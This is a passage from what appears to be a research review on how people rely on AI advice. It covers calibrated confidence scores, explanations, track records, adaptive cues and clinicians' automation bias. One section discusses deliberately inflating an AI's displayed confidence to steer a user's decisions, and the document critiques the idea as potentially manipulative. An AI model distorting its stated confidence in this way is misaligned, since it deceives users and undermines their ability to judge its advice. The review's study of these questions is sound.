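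*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) gives the best recent figures for stated confidence, from models that sorted texts into categories. It reports expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The median ECE over 15 tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models all had errors above 0.157. If the three Claude models' typical gap of about 7 points holds for photographs too, their stated confidence is accurate enough to be useful to the archivist.

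The very latest models have been tested on a related skill, declining to answer when unsure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4 percent. However, a model can score well on this measure by declining almost everything, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that probably knows few of the answers, is third with 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79 percent. Its net score of 67 suggests that it gets about 12 percent wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9 percent, so it still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer.

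### A machine that asks for help

An AI can also use its confidence to decide when to ask a person for help. Warmsley and colleagues tested this with two image classifiers, each right 80 percent of the time. For each of 50 images of things like cats, ships and airplanes, the classifier either asked for help or said it needed none. The participant then had five seconds to decide whether to label the image herself. She saw the classifier's label and confidence only afterwards.

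One classifier based its requests on the softmax probability. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the classifier's labels were right. Every participant worked with both. The table shows averages from the first round of the experiment, in which eight people took part.

| | Softmax probability | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels people replaced unnecessarily (of 40) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
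| Wrong labels people let through (of 10) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

H, as defined for the hotel reviews, rose from 0.77 to 0.90, and F fell from 0.48 to 0.24. Better vigilance should raise H and lower F, which few of the explanations discussed earlier did. Trust ratings also rose, by about 34 percent in this round and 52 percent in a second round with eight more people, although the two classifiers were equally accurate.

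The 16 participants were all engineers and scientists from the researchers' own laboratory, and all had experience with AI. The images were also so easy for people that someone who ignored the classifier and labelled everything would have been almost perfect, so the requests for help mainly showed people where to spend their effort. The archivist, though, often wouldn't know the answer even when the AI asked for her help. The conjecture study suggests another limit, because a model whose predicted success rate is six times its actual rate won't ask for help often enough.

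### Numbers, ranges and "I'm not sure"

Chatbots rarely state their confidence as a number, so users have to infer it from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people do this. Participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, each with the model's usual explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations left out useful information about reliability that was present in the token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, participants also mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

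In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Readers thought an answer was less likely to be right when the model expressed doubt. They also thought it was more likely to be right when the explanation was longer, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A designer who wants people to notice doubt should therefore keep the text around it short.

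Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's token probability, with "I am not sure" on low-confidence answers and "I am sure" on high-confidence ones. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates reliable phrasing, because each reader had seen both fitting and misleading phrases. Someone who learned from experience that the phrases were reliable might pay more attention to them.

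But matching the phrases to the model's confidence did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they had no one to ask and nowhere to look up a better one, so the warning was of little use.

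Words like "not sure" are also vague, since one reader may take them to mean 30 percent and another 60. A percentage avoids this, but when the AI estimates a quantity, the percentage needs a range to go with it. The archivist can't tell from "about 1890" whether the AI is 80 percent sure of 1885 to 1895 or of 1860 to 1920. Michael and colleagues tested models on such ranges by asking them to predict a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. On average, the models gave a 34 percent chance of being within one year, but the chance is about 10 percent according to US life tables. The study didn't test how people respond to ranges, but anyone who took the models' narrow ranges as a sign of knowledge would have been badly misled.

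### The user's own confidence

The archivist compares the AI's confidence with her own, and her own may affect her reliance on the AI more. In an experiment described in *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), 112 people judged whether an American earned more than $100,000 a year. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. They reported relying on the model 7.8 percent less when they were confident themselves, and 2.4 percent more when the model was confident.

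Papantonis and Belle conclude that human confidence has more than three times the effect of model confidence, but one of the four groups never saw the model's confidence, so the comparison understates its effect. In the group that saw only the prediction and the confidence figure, people reported relying on the model 9.8 percent more when its confidence was high, an effect at least as large as that of their own confidence. In the groups that also saw the model's accuracy for each answer, with or without explanations, the model's confidence made almost no difference. All these figures are self-reported.

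In three of the four groups, accuracy improved significantly when people's own confidence was low and the model's was high. Accuracy hardly changed when people's confidence was high and the model's was low. This is a sensible way to use advice as long as people know when they are right. If the archivist is sure of a date because she has misread a costume, even a perfectly calibrated confidence score may not make her look again. People in the image-classification study of delegation often misjudged their own ability in this way.

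Advice can also change how confident people feel. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could ask for advice written by ChatGPT, but the researchers had secretly removed an important step from it. People asked for the advice on 81 percent of the events, and were more likely to ask if they had little confidence in their own planning or a lot in the AI's.

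Plans written with the advice were about twice as complete as plans written without it, but only 15 percent included the step that the advice left out, compared with 30 percent of the others. People's confidence in themselves or in the AI did not predict whether they included it. Those who declined the advice may have been better planners to begin with, and a language model scored the plans, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, a confidence figure for the text could easily fail to reflect this kind of omission, because every sentence of the advice might be right even though the plan lacks a step.

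In a second study with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who received advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. If the archivist becomes more confident in her own date estimates after months of good suggestions, but no more accurate, she will compare the AI's stated confidence with her own inflated confidence.

### Is calibrated confidence the best signal?

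A single confidence figure, even a perfectly calibrated one, doesn't show why the AI is unsure. Suppose the AI is 60 percent confident in its dates for two photographs. One is so blurred that nobody could date it. The other is sharp but shows a regional costume that was missing from the AI's training data. The archivist can't do much about the first, but she may recognise the costume in the second. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance or from ambiguity in the case itself. They call the second kind epistemic, meaning that it comes from the AI's lack of knowledge. They argue that users especially need to see epistemic uncertainty, because it marks the cases that the AI's training has not prepared it for. They describe how this might work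 for a military analyst but report no experiment. It is also difficult to estimate how far a new case lies from the training data, so a figure for epistemic uncertainty could itself be wrong.

A more radical objection is that people don't follow probabilities strictly, so a distorted figure might lead them to better decisions. Suppose the archivist, who is right about 80 percent of photographs, distrusts machines and accepts the AI's answer over her own only when its stated confidence is at least 95 percent. On photographs where the AI is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence, she keeps her own answers and gets 10 fewer right in every 100 than if she had accepted the AI's. If the software added 6 points to every figure, she would see 96 percent, accept the AI's answers and gain those 10. Li and colleagues cite earlier proposals to adjust an AI's confidence to the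 people who use it, but leave open whether developers should be allowed to do this with good intentions.

But the adjustment suits only one user. A colleague who is also right 80 percent of the time, but takes the figures at face value, would see 81 percent on photographs where the AI is right 75 percent of the time. He would accept those answers and get 5 more in every 100 wrong than if he had relied on his own judgment. The archivist's own threshold may also change, and she can't learn what the figures mean if the software keeps altering them. If she finds out, she may come to distrust the AI's answers as well as its figures, as people did in the second city-photograph experiment. Li and colleagues also warn that where the stakes are high or the developer has an interest in the outcome, adjusting the figures could manipulate users into decisions that harm them.

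Software can adapt to its user without distorting the confidence it shows. In the first round of the experiment by Warmsley and colleagues, the classifier started by asking for help whenever its confidence was below 50 percent. It lowered this threshold by 5 points each time the person ignored a request and raised it by 5 points each time the person stepped in unasked, but the confidence it displayed stayed the same. The archivist's software could likewise flag more photographs if she tends to accept too much, without changing the 90 percent it shows her. But adapting to her habits isn't always right, because if she ignores requests when she has stopped paying attention, a classifier using the experiment's rule will ask for her help less and less often.

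## Which kind of transparency works best, alone or combined?

Zerilli and colleagues compare four kinds of transparency, but most experiments test only one. If confidence figures help people recognise cities and explanations mislead people about loans, the difference could come from the tasks rather than the kinds of transparency. Experiments that compare kinds on the same task only partly support the claim. People respond to confidence information, but in most of these comparisons it hasn't clearly made teams more accurate by itself, and in one an explanation did better. The most promising approach so far is to combine the AI's confidence with an estimate of how likely the user is to be right.

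### Confidence or an explanation?

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to use eight facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and chose between the two. Nine people saw only the AI's prediction, nine also saw its confidence, and nine saw the prediction with a chart of how much each fact contributed to it.

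People who saw the confidence figures switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was high. People who saw the chart or only the prediction switched at about the same rate whether its confidence was high or low. The researchers had thought the chart might show when a prediction was uncertain, because no single fact would stand out, but people don't seem to have read it that way.

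Neither the confidence figures nor the chart made people's final answers detectably more accurate. With only nine people in each group, even a fairly large effect could have gone undetected, but a broader comparison of 72 people with and without confidence figures also found no gain. In that comparison, people alone were right 65 percent of the time and the AI was right 75 percent of the time. The AI was more accurate than people even where its confidence was lowest, so someone relying only on the confidence figures could do no better than accept every prediction.

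*Confidence* did worse than explanation in a more direct comparison, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). In this experiment, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, students saw how it had calculated each vehicle's scores, which is a form of explanation. If the software had overlooked rain on the route, for example, the map showed a rain symbol but the software's chart did not. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these meant 90 and 60 percent.

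With the explanation, students accepted more correct recommendations, improved in sensitivity, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they rejected wrong recommendations only about as often as before, even though the display made the software's errors visible.

The confidence labels had no overall effect. Students did use them, accepting less advice, both right and wrong, when the software was only "somewhat" confident. This changed their bias from mission to mission without improving their sensitivity. Combining the labels with the explanation worked no better than the explanation alone, although the researchers had also expected a low-confidence label to make students study the explanation more closely when it mattered most.

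The labels could improve accuracy only slightly. A student with a sensitivity of 1.5 would be right 82.5 percent of the time if she used the best single bias for all missions, and 84.7 percent of the time if she adjusted her bias perfectly to each label. The explanation, in contrast, contained enough information to reveal the errors behind each wrong recommendation.

Showing the system's confidence can help much more when low confidence marks advice that is usually wrong. The same paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots got automated advice about ice on their aircraft. The advice was right 89 percent of the time when the system's confidence was high and only 25 percent when it was low. Pilots who saw this changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who saw only the system's overall reliability. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice,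 which worked well overall but meant they also rejected the advice that was correct.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed decisions by 242 people about loans and job applicants, and concluded that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy. When the AI was right, people's odds of being right were 2.8 times as high if its confidence was high, and about 1.5 times as high if they saw an explanation of the particular output rather than a general summary of the model. But everyone saw the confidence figures, so the first comparison is largely between easy and hard cases, and can't show that displaying confidence works better than displaying an explanation.

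The results for wrong advice suggest that the ranking may depend on the user. When the AI was wrong and unsure, explanations of the particular output seemed to make people who enjoy demanding thinking follow it more, and other people follow it less. This finding rests on only 133 decisions, and the percentages in the paper's text are far below those its statistical model implies, so the size of the effect is unclear.

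### Confidence or a track record?

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task from the earlier research on stated and observed accuracy. Participants read that the AI was either 60 or 90 percent accurate, and saw its confidence in each prediction, which was always between 50 and 80 percent for some people and between 80 and 100 percent for others. After 20 dates, people learned that the AI had got either 55 or 95 percent of them right. Everyone then saw the same 20 predictions for a second set of dates.

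In this second half, people who had seen the AI do well switched to its predictions much more often, by 0.75 standard deviations. A higher stated accuracy raised switching by 0.19 standard deviations. Higher confidence had no detectable effect, even though people believed the more confident AI was more likely to be right. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

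This influence wasn't always helpful. In the second half, the AI was right on 16 of the 20 dates regardless of its earlier score, while people were right on about 63 percent before they saw its predictions. People who had seen it score 55 percent followed it less and probably did worse as a result. The experiment also compared a generally confident AI with a generally unsure one, so it tested how an AI's overall confidence affects how much of its advice people accept. It didn't test whether people can use confidence to choose between an AI's answers.

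Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, found a similar order of importance for trust. A model's performance mattered most, and accurate confidence raised trust when performance dropped.

### Adding the user's own chance of being right

Users who know the AI's confidence still have to compare it with their own chance of being right, which people often misjudge. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of people's own confidence on a five-point scale lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42 percent.

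Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to supply the missing half of the comparison, the person's own chance of being right. They had 289 people judge incomes, starting with 20 cases without AI. Software inferred the rules each person seemed to be using, and the person corrected any that looked wrong. For every new case, the software applied those rules to similar cases with known answers and calculated how often the rules gave the right answer.

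Participants then judged 20 more cases. People without AI were right 72.1 percent of the time, and those who saw the AI's answers and confidence were right 72.0 percent of the time. The AI alone scored 70 percent. Three other groups got help based on both the AI's confidence and the estimate for the person:

- **Side by side.** People saw both estimates along with the AI's answer, and were right 75.8 percent of the time.
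- **Answer first.** People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but only on cases where they were more likely to be right. They scored 76.7 percent.
- **Hidden answer.** People always saw an explanation, but saw the AI's answer only if it was more likely to be right than they were. They scored 75.4 percent.

Only the answer-first group did significantly better than the group with confidence alone, though the other two came close. All three agreed with the AI less when it was wrong, clearly so in the answer-first and hidden-answer groups, so F fell. Agreement when it was right did not detectably change, so H held steady. However, when the person was more likely to be right but the AI was right too, hiding the AI's answer made people do worse than those in the other two groups, who could still see it.

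Teams could have improved further. People working without AI were right on about 80 percent of the cases the AI got right, which implies that they were right on about 54 percent of the cases it got wrong. At least one of the two, the person or the AI, was therefore right about 86 percent of the time. The best method closed about a third of the gap between 72 and 86 percent accuracy.

The estimate for the person is a performance metric by type of case, but it measures the user instead of the AI. This fits with Zerilli and colleagues, who prefer showing people how the AI compares with them, but here the benefit came from combining a metric with confidence. Building the estimate required 20 practice cases, a session of correcting rules, and a large set of past cases with known answers.

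*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) also included such a combination. The study compared six interface designs for planning meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants per design. Accuracy rose significantly when the interface showed the AI's confidence next to an estimate of the user's own performance. A chart of the AI's and the user's past results led to a smaller, uncertain gain in accuracy. Accuracy did not improve when users rated their own confidence and guessed the AI's, or when the AI asked them questions to make them reflect.

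The results for explanations are less clear. According to the paper's summary, written explanations improved accuracy, but its detailed results show a gain for visual explanations and no gain for detailed written reasoning. The tests were also for an increase within each design, so they don't establish that confidence worked better than the chart or the explanations. Across all the designs, there were 203 cases where people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, and they gave up their answer in 94 of them. In the 481 cases where they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they corrected themselves 200 times.

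### Do two kinds help more than one?

Two kinds of help can overlap so much that the second adds nothing. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), 180 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with help from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather. People were right about 80 percent of the time whether they saw information about the weather and other conditions, a one-sentence explanation of each recommendation, or both. Those who saw neither were right about 70 percent of the time.

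Although accuracy was similar, people who saw only explanations changed their answers to match the AI slightly more often. People who saw the conditions were better at identifying when the AI failed. Information about the conditions isn't strictly one of the four kinds of transparency, but like the list of features given to sales forecasters, it gives people something to judge the AI's output against. Srivastava and Feigh took the data for two of the four groups from their own earlier experiments, so differences between the participants may have affected the comparison.

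*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tested explanations of why the AI is unsure, which would seem to combine confidence and explanation more naturally. It compared them with explanations of the AI's verdict and with no explanation. People were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but neither type of explanation changed their confidence or their self-rated reliance on the AI.

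The table summarises these comparisons, several of which have no separate figures for right and wrong advice.

| Study | Kinds compared | Task | People | Acceptance of right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Confidence, explanation, neither | Predicting income | 27 | No separate figures | No separate figures | No detectable difference |
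| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Explanation and confidence, alone and together | Choosing vehicles | 131 | Higher with explanation; same with confidence | Same with either | Better with explanation; same with confidence |
| Cau and Spano | Explanation of one output or of the whole model, at high and low confidence | Loans and hiring | 242 | Higher with high confidence and with explanations of one output | Depended on the user (low-confidence cases only) | No overall figure |
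| Rechkemmer and Yin | Confidence, stated accuracy, observed accuracy | Speed dating | 1,224 | No separate figures | No separate figures | No comparison |
| Ma and colleagues | Confidence, with and without an estimate for the user | Predicting income | 289 | No detectable difference | Lower with the estimate | 72.0% without the estimate; 75.4–76.7% with it |
| Chen and colleagues | Explanations, confidence with an estimate for the user, past results, two prompts to reflect | Planning meals | 108 | No figures by design | No figures by design | Rose with confidence; unclear for explanations |
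| Srivastava and Feigh | Conditions, explanation, both, neither | Landing a probe | 180 | Tended to rise with any help | Tended to fall with any help | About 80% with any help; 70% without |

### Cues that appear only when trust looks wrong

People may stop noticing information that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a display that interrupts people only when they seem to trust the AI too much. Participants flew a simulated drone over roads to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or inspect a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time before a thunderstorm started and 50 percent afterward. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

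The software gave a cue when someone chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it for at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A control group got no cues. The table shows the results for the 116 people who inspected enough checkpoints.

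| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Team accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without cues hardly changed their behaviour, although they could see the storm and the reliability indicator. All the groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand once the storm started, especially those who got the written message. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the user's choice, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

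The differences in team accuracy could be due to chance, but the apparent gain from the written message is about as large as its effect on behaviour would produce. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86 percent of the time. If the drone got half of the remaining checkpoints right, the team would score about 73 percent when people inspected 63 percent of the checkpoints, and about 58 percent when they inspected 22 percent.

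The written message also significantly raised sensitivity compared with no cue, but sensitivity here measured the team's ability to tell damaged road from sound road, not a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong. People did better because they used the drone less during the storm. The analysis excluded 78 of the 194 participants, mostly for steering the drone away from the route, which left groups of 18 to 29.

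The method also depends on the software detecting when the AI has become less accurate than its user. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves, so they knew when to give a cue. In practice, software that can detect this could hand the inspection to the user instead of giving a cue. A cue leaves the choice to the user, which is useful if she might have information that the software lacks.

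### Letting users choose what to see

The other way to limit information is to let users request it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two studies with a similar vehicle task (*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 2025). Participants were given a fixed low level of information about the software's reasoning, a fixed high level, or a choice between the two.

When participants could choose, they asked for the high level of transparency on 41 percent of missions, and more often on missions they found difficult. Neither having the choice nor a fixed high level helped them use the advice more accurately, though the fixed high level made decisions faster. Choosing the high level may therefore have had little benefit. However, an analysis that pooled the research group's work on this task found better accuracy with a fixed high level.

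People's choices also suggest that users are less likely to request information when a mission looks easy, even if the software is wrong and the information would reveal the mistake. People didn't request more information when a decision was riskier, although checking matters more when an error does more harm. Cau and Spano mention another experiment in which explanations on request failed to reduce overreliance.

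### Dynamic allocation remains untested against explanations

None of these experiments gave dynamic allocation to one group and explanations to another, so they don't test the part of the claim that ranks allocation above explanations for keeping people alert. They also don't test how allocation compares with track records and confidence figures for that purpose.

A few experiments come close. In the answer-first method of Ma and colleagues, the software changes the order of work from case to case, but the person always makes the final decision. In the larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues, some people had to decide whether to hand each case to the AI without seeing its prediction. They delegated more often when the AI's confidence was high, just as people who saw the predictions switched to them more often when confidence was high. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the two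 groups.

The fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier favours dividing cases over showing people the AI's predictions, but as a way to improve accuracy rather than vigilance.

### Why rankings differ between tasks

Much of the disagreement makes sense once we ask what a perfect user could have done with the information. Its value is

gain in accuracy = share of cases where it changes the decision × (accuracy of the new decisions − accuracy of the old ones)

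In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, replacing the AI's low-confidence predictions with people's own would have lowered accuracy, so a calibrated confidence figure was no help there. In the experiment with the pilots, low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time. If there are two options, using the confidence figure to reject such advice would raise accuracy on those cases from 25 to 75 percent.

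Explanations vary just as much. The vehicle display let people check the software's calculation against the map, but the income chart gave them nothing to check it against. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mostly on wrong predictions and did not change accuracy. Explanations may rank below confidence in an experiment only because the ones it used were impossible to check.

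A track record is most useful when people misjudge how good the AI is, or when its reliability has changed. It adds little for someone who already relies on the AI about the right amount.

Workload could also affect which kind of transparency works best. The students had only the vehicle task to do, with up to 25 seconds for each decision. The researchers note that graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, helped in earlier experiments where people had a second task. Someone with no time to study an explanation may benefit more from a single word about the AI's confidence.

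### What a fair four-way experiment would need

To compare the four kinds of transparency, researchers could randomly assign people who check expense claims for errors to six groups. One would see only the AI's verdict. Three would see the verdict along with an explanation, the AI's track record by type of claim, or its confidence. A fifth would work under dynamic allocation, with the AI deciding some claims and passing on the rest. The sixth would work without AI, to show which claims people handle better than the AI does. If there are no such claims, no kind of transparency can help much.

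The allocation group needs its own comparison group, to separate the effect of doing the work from the effect of the information that a hand-over gives. If the AI hands over foreign receipts because it often misreads them, the comparison group should see all the claims, with a label marking the AI as unreliable on foreign receipts. If the allocation group does better, the division of work itself helps.

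The researchers should also calculate beforehand how much a perfect user could gain from each display. Otherwise they might compare a detailed explanation with a confidence figure that has only two levels, as in the vehicle experiment, and mistake a difference in the amount of information for a difference between kinds of transparency.

Measuring acceptance is harder under dynamic allocation, because nobody sees the claims the AI decides. If the researchers count these as accepted, H can rise and F can fall just because the sorting rule is good. To measure vigilance separately, they could make the AI worse at ordinary claims halfway through, without announcing it, and record how long each group takes to notice. They should also measure the time people spend, since a method that adds two points of accuracy but doubles the time may not be worth using.

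The experiment would have to be large. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers need about 140 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The seven groups described here would need nearly 1,000 people, before adding any combinations. With nine people per group, as in the three-way comparison by Zhang and colleagues, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

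## Do the findings hold for people at work and for AI agents?

Doctors make the same mistakes with AI as paid volunteers do, ignoring some good advice and following some bad advice. But the balance between the two varies so much across medical studies that a laboratory figure is a poor guide to what will happen in a clinic. There is much less evidence about people who work with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. In one experiment with 248 people, letting users edit an agent's plan and approve its actions didn't help them judge when to trust it.

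### What paid volunteers can and can't show

In a typical experiment on reliance, someone recruited online works alone for an hour or less, earns a small bonus for right answers, and gets advice containing errors the researcher chose. Researchers simulated the AI in about a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers reward participants, covers only money because that is participants' main reason for taking part.

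*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams from the past decade. Games were among the more common settings, but studies have moved towards applied, higher-stakes work since 2020. The review calls for more research that follows teams over time and in their usual surroundings.

Researchers have a practical reason to use an AI that makes more mistakes than a good one would. To see how 100 people respond to ten wrong outputs each, they need 5,000 decisions if the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and 50,000 if it is right 98 percent of the time. The second experiment would cost about ten times as much, and each volunteer would have to make 500 decisions.

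This makes the measured acceptance rates especially hard to apply to work. Someone who meets an error in every second or third case has good reason to keep looking for them, and might stop looking if only one case in fifty had an error. But a professional also knows more about the task and has more to lose from a mistake. These differences affect acceptance in opposite ways, so we can't correct a laboratory figure just by raising or lowering it.

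Findings about trust over time may not hold either. A one-session experiment can show that people turn away from an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. It can't show whether they would still avoid it after using it for a year, or how quickly people become complacent or lose their skills over months. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that human vigilance declines with fatigue and mental load. A short session with a single task involves little of either.

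Explanations may have done poorly partly because of who was reading them. A volunteer who has never approved a loan can't easily tell a good reason for refusing one from a bad one, while a loan officer might notice at once that the AI has misread the applicant's income. Other results are more likely to hold for people at work. Even a motivated expert can't find an error from a display that gives no sign of it, and the break-even condition applies to experts and volunteers alike because it is arithmetic.

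### Clinicians who keep their own answers

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies in which clinicians diagnosed real past cases with the help of an AI. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the group sizes it lists add up to 314 clinicians. In all four studies, clinicians gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

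Clinicians' final answers matched the AI's in 79 percent of cases, but mostly because the clinician had already reached the same answer. Clinicians changed their minds in only 8 percent of cases. To measure the AI's influence, the researchers took clinicians' agreement with the AI after the advice and subtracted their agreement before it, correcting both figures for chance. This "influence index" ranged from about 0 in the MRI study to 0.27 in the X-ray study.

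Two other measures show whether the influence was good or bad:

automation bias = (odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice) / (odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice)

self-anchoring = (odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice) / (odds of giving up a wrong answer for right advice)

A score above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the correct response.

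| Task | Clinicians | AI's accuracy | Automation bias | Self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

In the endoscopy study, by far the largest, clinicians who were wrong and received correct advice kept their answer about twice as often as they corrected it. So they accepted roughly a third of the correct advice that contradicted them, almost the same as the 34 percent in the ten pooled datasets of Berger and colleagues. On this evidence, medical training doesn't remove the reluctance to accept good advice.

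The radiologists who read MRI scans almost never made an error by following the AI, but they also ignored nearly all the advice that would have corrected them. Even so, they would have gained almost nothing by always following the AI, because it was right 80 percent of the time and they were right 79 percent of the time by themselves. To do much better, they would have had to work out who was right when they and the AI disagreed.

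Another measure, "appropriate influence", was slightly below zero overall, which would mean that clinicians relied on the AI less appropriately than chance would predict. The low score is partly due to how the researchers defined the measure. When a clinician is right from the start and the AI agrees, her reliance counts as appropriate only if her confidence rises. A radiologist who starts with the highest possible confidence can't get credit for such a case, although she has done nothing wrong.

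### Does experience make people more vigilant?

In the ECG study, novices changed a quarter of their answers after seeing the AI's advice, and experts changed 6 percent. The advice roughly doubled the novices' odds of being right, while the experts' gain could have been due to chance.

The published scores imply that when novices had a wrong answer, they accepted right advice about two thirds of the time, and when they had a right answer, they gave it up after wrong advice about 40 percent of the time. For experts, the figures were about a quarter and an eighth. The experts therefore resisted both good and bad advice more than the novices did. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a stronger bias towards their own answers than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

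The ECG study had only 21 participants, too few to be conclusive. In the endoscopy study, specialists and trainees had similar scores for both automation bias and self-anchoring, and the small differences could have been due to chance. A designer who assumed that trainees need protection from AI advice and specialists need persuading would be relying mainly on the smaller studies.

Campagner and colleagues also conclude that explanations made self-anchoring worse in the MRI and ECG studies, but the evidence for this is weak. In the MRI study, the differences between scores with and without explanations could be due to chance. In the ECG study, doctors saw each explanation only after they had responded to the AI's advice, so it had less opportunity to affect their decisions. The researchers had also made 40 percent of those explanations wrong or partly irrelevant.

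Having the clinicians answer first may explain some of the self-anchoring. Three of the four AIs were simulated, and the clinicians filled in online questionnaires rather than treating patients.

### Clinicians who follow bad advice

Other studies of clinicians found much more deference. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI were correct, to establish its credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so experience reduced the effect, but it was still large.

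Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

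Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger still for doctors who read the recommendations.

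All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The training did not fully protect them, though it may have helped. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

Both experiments compared wrong advice only with right advice, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from losing good advice rather than from the harm done by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below that level, so bad advice did cause harm in that study.

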